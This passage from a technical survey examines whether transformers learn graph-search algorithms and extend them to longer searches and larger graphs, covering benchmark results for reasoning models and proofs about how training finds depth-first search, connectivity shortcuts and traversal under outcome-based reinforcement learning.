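A model that learns to write its search correctly may still do so only for numbers of steps like those it saw in training. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a task whose graphs have no forks. Each graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes each, and the model must determine whether two given nodes are connected. If they are, they are n steps apart.

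Answering immediately is hard because no small part of the graph is enough to infer the answer. Abbe and colleagues measure this with the *globality degree*, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry a usable amount of information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n as the input grows. In the cycle task, the globality degree is at least n, since any n−1 edges look the same in both cases.

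They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently start learning a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the *globality barrier* and prove it for a variant of the cycle task under certain assumptions. In their experiments, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with n for models of 10 to 85 million parameters. The smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when n was 7 or more.

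On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, by contrast, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. It apparently relied on clues such as how many edges each node had. Saparov and colleagues built the balanced distribution because of this same problem.

A depth-first trace avoids the barrier because each new node depends on only a few earlier tokens. Models that wrote such a trace learned the cycle task easily. Abbe and colleagues then trained a model on searches of 6 steps and tested it on searches of 12, keeping the graph at 24 nodes. The model had perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the longer searches.

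Their remedy, the *inductive scratchpad*, gives the model the same kind of problem at every step. The written answer is a series of states, and on a cycle each state is the current node. When the model writes the next state, an attention mask hides all earlier states except the latest, and the position numbers restart as if that state came directly after the graph. A model trained this way on 6-step searches could also carry out 12-step ones.

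This result belongs to the third question because the graph stayed the same size. In arithmetic, models using the format have handled larger inputs than they were trained on. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. On addition, they went from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 when the problem was written in a less natural way. The parity method and the first addition method put random spaces into the input, much like the random blanks in Saparov and colleagues' traces.

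Graphs with forks would be a harder test. On a cycle, the model only has to keep track of its current node, but a general search also has to keep track of which nodes it has visited. Each state would have to include that record, so the states would grow with the graph. The format removes one reason for failure on longer searches, but the model would still have to read and update a longer record.

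Some other networks repeat the same step by design. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a graph neural network matched to a standard shortest-path algorithm will give correct answers on larger graphs if its training loss is low enough. The network can also handle longer paths by running for more rounds. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it has to learn to repeat the step across layers.

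### Testing on larger graphs than in training

Trained transformers have had some success in experiments that test them on larger graphs. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses small mazes in which a model writes either the shortest path or a depth-first search trace, including backtracking. A larger grid would introduce node names the model had never seen, so the researchers kept the grid fixed and let the maze fill more of it. Models trained on both tasks generalized better to mazes with more nodes than models trained on one, and each task helped with the other. The trace may teach the model to follow the maze while the shortest path teaches it to look ahead, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't establish this.

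Pretrained language models can also write longer searches than most of those in their training data. In *Less is More* (2025), a model adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 99.2% on longer depth-first traces and 99.6% on longer breadth-first ones. Two other adaptation methods scored 77% to 87%. More than three quarters of the training traces had 19 nodes or fewer, but some were longer, so many of the test traces had lengths that were uncommon in training but not entirely new.

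*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) trained transformers from scratch to imitate several search algorithms. The transformers generalised well over a short range but less well over longer ones. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) found that training on intermediate steps substantially improved shortest-path answers on layered graphs. Together, these experiments suggest that a written search is the better starting point for larger graphs, but none shows that a transformer stays accurate as graphs keep growing.

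### Large reasoning models

Current reasoning models can search much larger graphs than the small models above. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In an early comparison on one 30×30 maze in *Dualformer* (2024), however, a small model trained on search traces found a shortest path, while OpenAI's o1-preview drew a path through the walls. A single maze doesn't tell us much, and systematic tests followed.

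Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues first tested models on an existing benchmark, NLGraph. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, found correct paths in 99% and 96% of its hard cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, which are not reasoning models, found them in 75% and 79%. But these hard cases are random graphs with an expected lookahead below 2, so the researchers built new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start.

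Every model's accuracy eventually fell to about zero on these graphs. The reasoning models held up to longer lookaheads, dropping at roughly 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. OpenAI's full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of paths with two branches and none with more. When the researchers rewrote the graphs as facts in ordinary sentences and asked only for the next step of a proof, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy then levelled off near 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four, the rates expected from guessing.

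In this test, graph size grows with both lookahead and the number of branches. If every branch is about as long as the correct path, a graph with lookahead 100 has about 200 edges with two branches and 1,600 with 16. So the earlier collapse with more branches could come from the harder choice between branches or from the longer edge list.

In a control without any choices, the models only had to follow a plain chain from one edge to the next. Accuracy was higher but still fell quickly at large depths. When the edges were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. Their trouble on chains was therefore finding the next edge in a long shuffled list, which is the same edge lookup that small models learn easily.

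Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models don't truly generalise, but the falling accuracy alone doesn't prove this. A model that used the right method throughout and made each lookup correctly 99.9% of the time would still complete only 61% of 500-edge chains.

Two other observations suggest that the failures involve more than occasional slips. The models wrote less as lookahead increased, and the reasoning models rarely reached their length limits. The researchers also read R1's working for 20 graphs on which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 it had missed a necessary edge partway through, and in 5 it had overlooked a whole branch at the start. It then searched the rest of the graph consistently and gave up. A careful search would have checked the list again before concluding that no path existed.

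How much the collapse matters depends on the application. In a large knowledge graph built from Wikidata, 99% of node pairs have a lookahead of 100 or less. In a collection of written mathematical proofs, half are at most 16 lines long and three quarters are at most 32. If proof length is comparable to lookahead, many ordinary proofs fall in the range where these models failed.

Later models also lose accuracy on larger problems. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 0.77 on systematic enumeration at the sixth level of graph size, but below 0.4 on tasks the paper classifies as exploration.

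### Separating path length from graph size

Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, better separate graph size from path length by varying the two independently. They give a model about 200,000 tokens of text containing descriptions of scientific papers, their reference lists and unrelated material. The model must work out which papers are connected by a series of citations, followed in either direction. Each connected group is a tree of 100 to 250 papers. They add false paths from both ends of the main path so that searching backward is no easier than searching forward.

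The questions are split equally among three kinds: whether one paper is connected to another, which of several papers is connected, and how many papers are connected. The table gives accuracy over all three kinds combined, with path length measured in papers.

| Model | Shorter paths | Paths of 32 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% (4 to 16 papers) | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (8 papers) | 54% |
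| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% (4 papers) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% (4 papers) | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 63–66% (4 papers) | about 34–42% |

The four models in the last row got every counting question wrong. Counting made up about a third of the test, so their scores of 63–66% on short paths mean they answered nearly all the other questions correctly.

Path length mattered most for deciding whether papers were connected. When paths had 16 or more papers, both GPT-5.6 models and the Qwen models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. Counting requires a complete search, and group size affected it most. As groups grew from 100 to 250 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 79% to 25% on counting, and the other three models that could count at all fell to 5% or less.

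The weaker models seem to stop too early. Luna chose the right paper from a list in 68% of cases, and the smallest Qwen model did so in 72%. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was always wrong, accuracy fell to 14% and 15%, and the models wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Asking for more reasoning effort helped only Luna, whose accuracy rose from 38% to 48% while it wrote eight times as much.

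Each setting had at most 100 examples, so small differences aren't reliable. Part of the difficulty may also come from finding citations in long texts. Lengthening the texts from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens made no statistically significant difference, but the researchers didn't test shorter ones.

### Does scale bring robust search?

Saparov and colleagues concluded from their small models that increasing scale would not lead to robust search, and that future transformers would not solve the task with standard training. Large models have since handled much larger graphs than the ones in those experiments. When Tomlinson and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason, it was nearly perfect on graphs of 101 nodes.

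Scores are also high on GraphWalks, a benchmark in which models carry out breadth-first search on a graph in the prompt. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists GPT-5.2 at 94% on prompts below 128,000 tokens. For longer prompts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, gives the same 80.0% for prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens, and 97.7% for the simpler task of naming a node's parents. The model therefore rarely fails at single lookups even at that length, and most of its remaining errors arise when it has to combine them.

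These results show that transformers aren't limited to searching small graphs, but they don't show that model size alone explains the improvement. The large models also differ from the small ones in training data, reinforcement learning and how much they write. GPT-5.2 needed its written reasoning to succeed, which is consistent with the small models' difficulty in searching within one forward pass.

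The conclusion is better supported if "robust" means that accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the graph. No large model tested over a wide enough range of sizes has met that standard, although OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those tested in *GraphNIAH*. Ma and Sojoudi likewise describe the search in trained large models as approximate and guided by heuristics.

The errors in large models suggest that making models larger may not be the most important change. R1 missed edges and didn't check for them, and weaker models in *GraphNIAH* answered "no" before finishing their searches. A model could avoid both mistakes by keeping a list of unexplored nodes and answering "no" only when the list is empty. A fair test would train models of several sizes to do this, give them equal computation, and let them write entire searches on graphs larger than those in training.

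## Proofs and tests of when training finds a search algorithm

Scaling experiments measure how often training succeeds, but a failed run doesn't show whether the model needed more time, better data or a different design. A few recent proofs describe how the weights change during training and where they end up. All of them use a simplified model to make this possible, and their guarantees hold only for particular kinds of training data.

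### Learning depth-first search from one relabelled trace

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find weights like those in their two-head construction for DFS if part of the model is fixed in advance. They fix layer 1, which copies the preceding token, and the value matrices, which determine what each head adds or subtracts after a match. Training has to find the matches, meaning which edges and which written moves the current node should attend to.

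The training data contain a single search pattern. In the training graph, a chain of three edges leads from the start to a hub with K dead-end children. The goal is unreachable, so the search visits every child, returns to the hub each time, and finally goes back up the chain. Training uses the 2K+2 moves that enter the hub from its parent, visit all the children and return to the parent. Ma and Sojoudi average the loss over every relabelling of the N nodes, of which there are about 2 × 10¹³ when N = 16.

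This averaging simplifies the mathematics. The trainable weights form four N × N matrices, which contain 1,024 numbers when N is 16. Every node appears in every role equally often, so the gradient is the same for node 5 as for node 9. Within each matrix, it depends only on whether an entry pairs a node with itself or with another node. Matrices that start with one value on the diagonal and one everywhere else therefore keep that form throughout training, and eight numbers describe all four. The table shows how these numbers change with training time t, leaving out constants.

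| Head | Current node compared with | Same node | Different node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | the first node of an edge | a₂: 2 log t | b₂: falls to 0 |
| Forward | a node in the trace | a₁: unchanged | b₁: 2 log t |
| Backtracking | the node where a move arrived | g₁: (1 − 1/N) log t | d₁: −(1/N) log t |
| Backtracking | the node that a move left | g₂: (1 − 1/N) log t | d₂: −(1/N) log t |

An unvisited child scores a₂. A visited node loses b₁ for each appearance in the trace, which nearly cancels the a₂ it may receive as a child. The parent scores g₁ − d₁, which grows as log t.

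### Why one signal grows twice as fast

Let X be the score of an unvisited child and Y the score of the parent. When there is an unvisited child, the parent is the main wrong candidate, and its probability is roughly e^(Y−X). Training raises X at about this rate and lowers Y. When the search has to return, the parent competes with nodes whose scores stay near zero. The probability of a mistake is then roughly e^(−Y), and training raises Y at about that rate. If we set all the constants to 1, the two scores follow

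dX/dt = e^(Y−X) and dY/dt = e^(−Y) − e^(Y−X).

One solution is X = log(t²/6) and Y = log(t/3). The first equation becomes 2/t = 2/t, and the second becomes 1/t = 3/t − 2/t. The child's score therefore grows as 2 log t and the parent's as log t. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the full system has the same growth rates, with different constants.

This gives the order that DFS requires. An unvisited child scores about log t higher than the parent, and the parent scores about log t higher than everything else. Both margins grow during training, so the probability of either mistake falls roughly as 1/t. In the original construction, the researchers chose c₁ > c₂ by hand, but here training produces the same ordering.

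The training loss can't reach zero, because each trace names one child even when several are equally valid. Ma and Sojoudi therefore measure error by the total probability that the model gives to invalid moves. They prove that this error approaches zero for every valid search on every directed graph with the same N nodes, falling at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N).

The slightly slower rate comes from returns to the start node. The background scores d₁ and d₂ cancel for every other candidate, but an extra d₂ remains for the start node and slowly becomes more negative. The training moves never return to the start, so training does not correct this drift.

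### The test on 300 graphs

Ma and Sojoudi tested the theory with N = 16 and K = 8. They collected 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs, some with cycles. The search had to move forward in 39,715 of these states, return to an ordinary parent in 20,388, and return to the start in 4,222. The error fell as t^(−1.000) for the first two kinds and as t^(−0.9375) for returns to the start, matching the predicted exponent of −15/16.

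These exponents come from following the eight numbers up to t = 10⁹. Training the full matrices for ten million steps, up to t = 500,000, gave nearly the same growth rates. Each step used only 128 random relabellings. The matrices at first moved far from the symmetric form but later returned to it, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on taking an exact average over all relabellings.

The model learned some moves much later than others. Its top choice was correct for all returns from t ≈ 5 and for most forward moves from t ≈ 40 (about 800 training steps). The exceptions were 5,625 states in which the current node had an edge back to its parent. In those states, the model's top choice became correct only at t ≈ 18,000 (about 360,000 steps).

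Adding an edge 5→7 to the running example shows the difficulty. When the search reaches node 5, it should continue to node 2. But node 7 is now both the parent and a visited child, so both heads contribute to its score. The backtracking head gives it g₁ − d₁, and the forward head gives it a₂ − b₁. This second term is zero in the construction but settles at about 4.8 in training. The model chooses node 2 only once b₁, the penalty for a visited node, exceeds g₁ − d₁. The training graph has no edge back to a parent, so these states never contribute to the loss.

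The guarantee covers graphs much denser than the training graph, which has only 11 edges when K is 8. It doesn't cover a graph with a 17th node, because each node has its own coordinate and a new node would need rows and columns that training on 16 nodes never adjusted. According to the formulas, a person could copy the eight numbers into larger matrices and still get valid moves, because the ordering of the scores doesn't depend on N.

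### Does the proof contradict the failed experiments?

The best-known failures in Saparov and colleagues' scaling experiments come from models that search in one forward pass, a task that Ma and Sojoudi's training proof doesn't cover. The closer comparison is with the three-layer models that continue a DFS trace, for which learning also became harder as graphs grew. Several differences could explain this:

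- Ma and Sojoudi supply layer 1 and the value matrices. Their model doesn't have to discover that it should copy the preceding token, or that visited nodes should count against a move.
- They use linear attention in layer 2, so adding more edges doesn't dilute a correct match, as it can with softmax.
- Their traces include the returns, which Saparov and colleagues leave out, so the next move always starts from the newest written node.
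- Ma and Sojoudi choose favourable starting values. If all the weights start out equal, the backtracking head can stay inactive forever in exact arithmetic, although rounding errors or random sampling usually set it going.
- The theorem has no time limit. Its constants depend on N in a way that the proof doesn't spell out, so larger graphs could take far longer.

The results are compatible because a model can be guaranteed to learn DFS eventually at every size and still fail more often within a fixed budget. The proof shows that the attention matches are learnable once everything else is in place, which suggests that the difficulty lies in learning the other parts. Huang and colleagues' proof for multi-token prediction covers one of those parts, how layer 1 learns to copy the preceding token, but only for path-star graphs with two arms of three nodes.

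### How distant nodes can teach a shortcut

Training can also fail because of the data, even when the model can represent the right algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* proves this for models that decide which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected, without writing out steps. The model receives each node's row of the graph's adjacency matrix and has no causal mask. To simplify the analysis, each layer appends its output to the node's vector instead of adding it, and attention uses a ReLU instead of softmax.

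Such a model with L layers can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. A node's reach triples with each layer because it can copy from any node whose stored set overlaps with its own. If both sets extend r edges, the two nodes can be 2r edges apart, and the copied set extends another r edges, for a total of 3r. In the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found, a node copies from a node already in its set, so its reach only doubles.

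With two layers the limit is nine edges. Suppose nodes 1 to 10 form a chain, and each node's set initially contains itself and its neighbours. The set at node 1 can then grow as follows:

| Stage | Node 1 copies from | Shared node | Farthest node in the set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The researchers prove that no choice of non-negative weights lets a model with L layers handle every graph with a longest distance of 3^L + 1. With two layers, for example, the eleventh node in a chain would be too far from the first. In their experiments, two-layer models were over 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances.

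Two separate ten-node chains are therefore within the limit of a two-layer model, but the two-layer models trained on random 20-node graphs failed on them. The paper attributes the failure to training graphs that contain connected nodes more than nine edges apart. The algorithm can't detect that these nodes are connected, but the training answer is still "connected", so training rewards any other signal that makes this answer more likely.

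That signal is the number of neighbours each node has. As in Ma and Sojoudi's proof, relabelling symmetry leaves two kinds of weights, one for comparing a node with itself and one that treats all nodes alike. In the first layer, the first kind can compute A², where A is the adjacency matrix with each node also counted as its own neighbour. The entry of A² for nodes i and j counts the neighbours they share. The second kind can compute dᵢdⱼ, the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts.

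On random graphs, the product of two nodes' neighbour counts is a useful guess at whether they are connected, because nodes with many neighbours usually are. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes. Every node has ten neighbours, counting itself, so the product is 100 for every pair. The number of shared neighbours gives the correct answer, because it is ten for two nodes in the same group and zero for two nodes in different groups.

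Both kinds of weights grow at first, because most connected pairs in the training data are easy. In an experiment with a one-layer model and eight-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, disconnected graphs push the shortcut's weights down because the shortcut predicts false connections in them, while connected graphs beyond the model's reach push those weights up. The paper proves that if the downward push is strong enough, the shortcut's weights go to zero and only the algorithm remains.

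This suggests removing training graphs whose distances exceed the model's limit. When the researchers removed all graphs with distances above nine, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the two ten-node chains and improved on the two fully connected groups. Keeping a small share of graphs beyond the limit did little harm, but removing too many hard graphs hurt performance. A one-layer model, whose limit is three, did best when training included distances of up to three. With a maximum of two, it didn't extend to the harder test chains, and with a maximum of four, it struggled on both easy and hard chains.

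The shortcut theorem doesn't explain every failure. Adding layers didn't fix the original models, even though it put every training graph within their limit. Three layers have a limit of 27, and nodes in a 20-node graph can be at most 19 edges apart. The paper's explanation, which is based on experiments rather than the proof, is that models also need training examples close to their limit. This fits with what Saparov and colleagues found, that models learn search poorly from random graphs with short lookaheads.

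### Learning to write the path backward first

A single layer with ordinary softmax attention can learn to find a path in a tree if it is allowed to write the route from the goal to the root before giving the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*. Their prompts store both nodes of an edge at one position, so Ma and Sojoudi's lower bound for one layer doesn't apply.

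Writing the path from the goal to the root takes one attention head, which looks up the parent of the newest written node at each step. To give the path in the normal order, the model first writes it backward and then reverses it. In the running example, it writes 5 7 5 2 after the goal. At node 7, the edge list allows either 3 or 5 as the next node. The model goes back to 5 because the first head attends to the moves already written, which include the step from 5 to 7 but none involving 3. When the current node is the root, a second head switches the direction by changing a marker, stored with every step, from "backward" to "forward".

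Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds both heads' attention weights starting from zero, with the value matrices fixed. Training uses perfect binary trees, where every non-leaf node has two children and all leaves are at the same depth, and gives the model every correct intermediate step, including the direction markers. The trained model generalises to trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as their node names come from the training vocabulary. It may need a lower training loss to generalise to larger trees and longer paths. In a test on 1,024 trees whose nodes had up to three children, the error approached zero.

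A path-star graph is a tree, so the guarantee covers the task on which ordinary path-output training fails. The difference is that the written answer makes every step the model has to learn a lookup with one correct result, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed-path experiments. Ma and Sojoudi point out that trees don't require genuine search, unlike general directed graphs, where the path back from the goal can also branch.

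### Reward for the final answer

The proofs above assume that the training data give the correct output. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Wang, Shen and colleagues (*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, 2025) analyse reinforcement learning on a fixed graph that the model has partly learned from example paths. They prove that if a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, the basic method, *policy gradient*, has the same loss as ordinary training on the model's own correct paths.

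The advantage over a fixed dataset comes from exploration. Example paths teach the model how often each next node appeared for a given goal and current node. If the model writes a correct path that was missing from the examples, the new path becomes training data. However, Wang and colleagues found that the model's paths keep becoming less varied during training, even after it has solved every training pair. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves variety but can reduce accuracy.

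A model that learns only from its own successes must sometimes succeed for the right reason. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on easy examples. Each graph in the paper consists of two separate chains, each with n nodes. A one-layer model with linear attention starts from a given node on one chain and writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. It is rewarded only if it reaches the correct end. The chains have no forks, so the task requires traversal but no backtracking.

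The reward doesn't depend on the route the model takes. A model that usually steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never changes chains would also end in the right place, after a very long walk. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that policy gradient leads to a direct traversal, in which nearly every written step follows the next edge. Training time grows at most as n² if a constant share of the examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end and the rest are sufficiently hard. The researchers believe the second condition is unnecessary, since training also worked with examples of intermediate difficulty.

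If every example starts far from the end, the model learns almost nothing for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model often jumps to a distant node or to the other chain, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If each step has a 20% chance of a jump, a two-step attempt avoids jumping 64% of the time, but a 100-step attempt does so only about twice in ten billion tries. On long chains, the reward is then almost random and gives little information about which steps were good. This resembles the all-or-nothing feedback on path-star graphs, where mixing in shorter arms also helped.

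The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for forward over backward steps and has fixed value matrices. In experiments without either condition, models trained on chains of 12 nodes reached the right end in 99.3% of cases and did so by direct traversal in 94.2%. Models trained only on examples that needed at most four steps solved every test example of up to 11 steps by direct traversal.

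Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models on shuffled systems of equations, where each value can depend on up to two others. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, but not on the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on problems of depth 14, where depth is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the requested value.

| Depth of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
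|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on the hardest problems left both models near the accuracy expected from guessing between the two possible answers, 0 and 1. A control experiment with equally varied training problems confirmed that the easy problems themselves mattered. On a simpler version with a single chain of equations, the researchers had another language model classify 100 of the Qwen model's correct solutions. In 98, the Qwen model had traced the chain back from the requested value and then computed forward, without having been shown this method. These steps are much like the two stages in Yang and colleagues' proof. However, language models trained only on very easy problems failed at depth 14, unlike the small models on chains.
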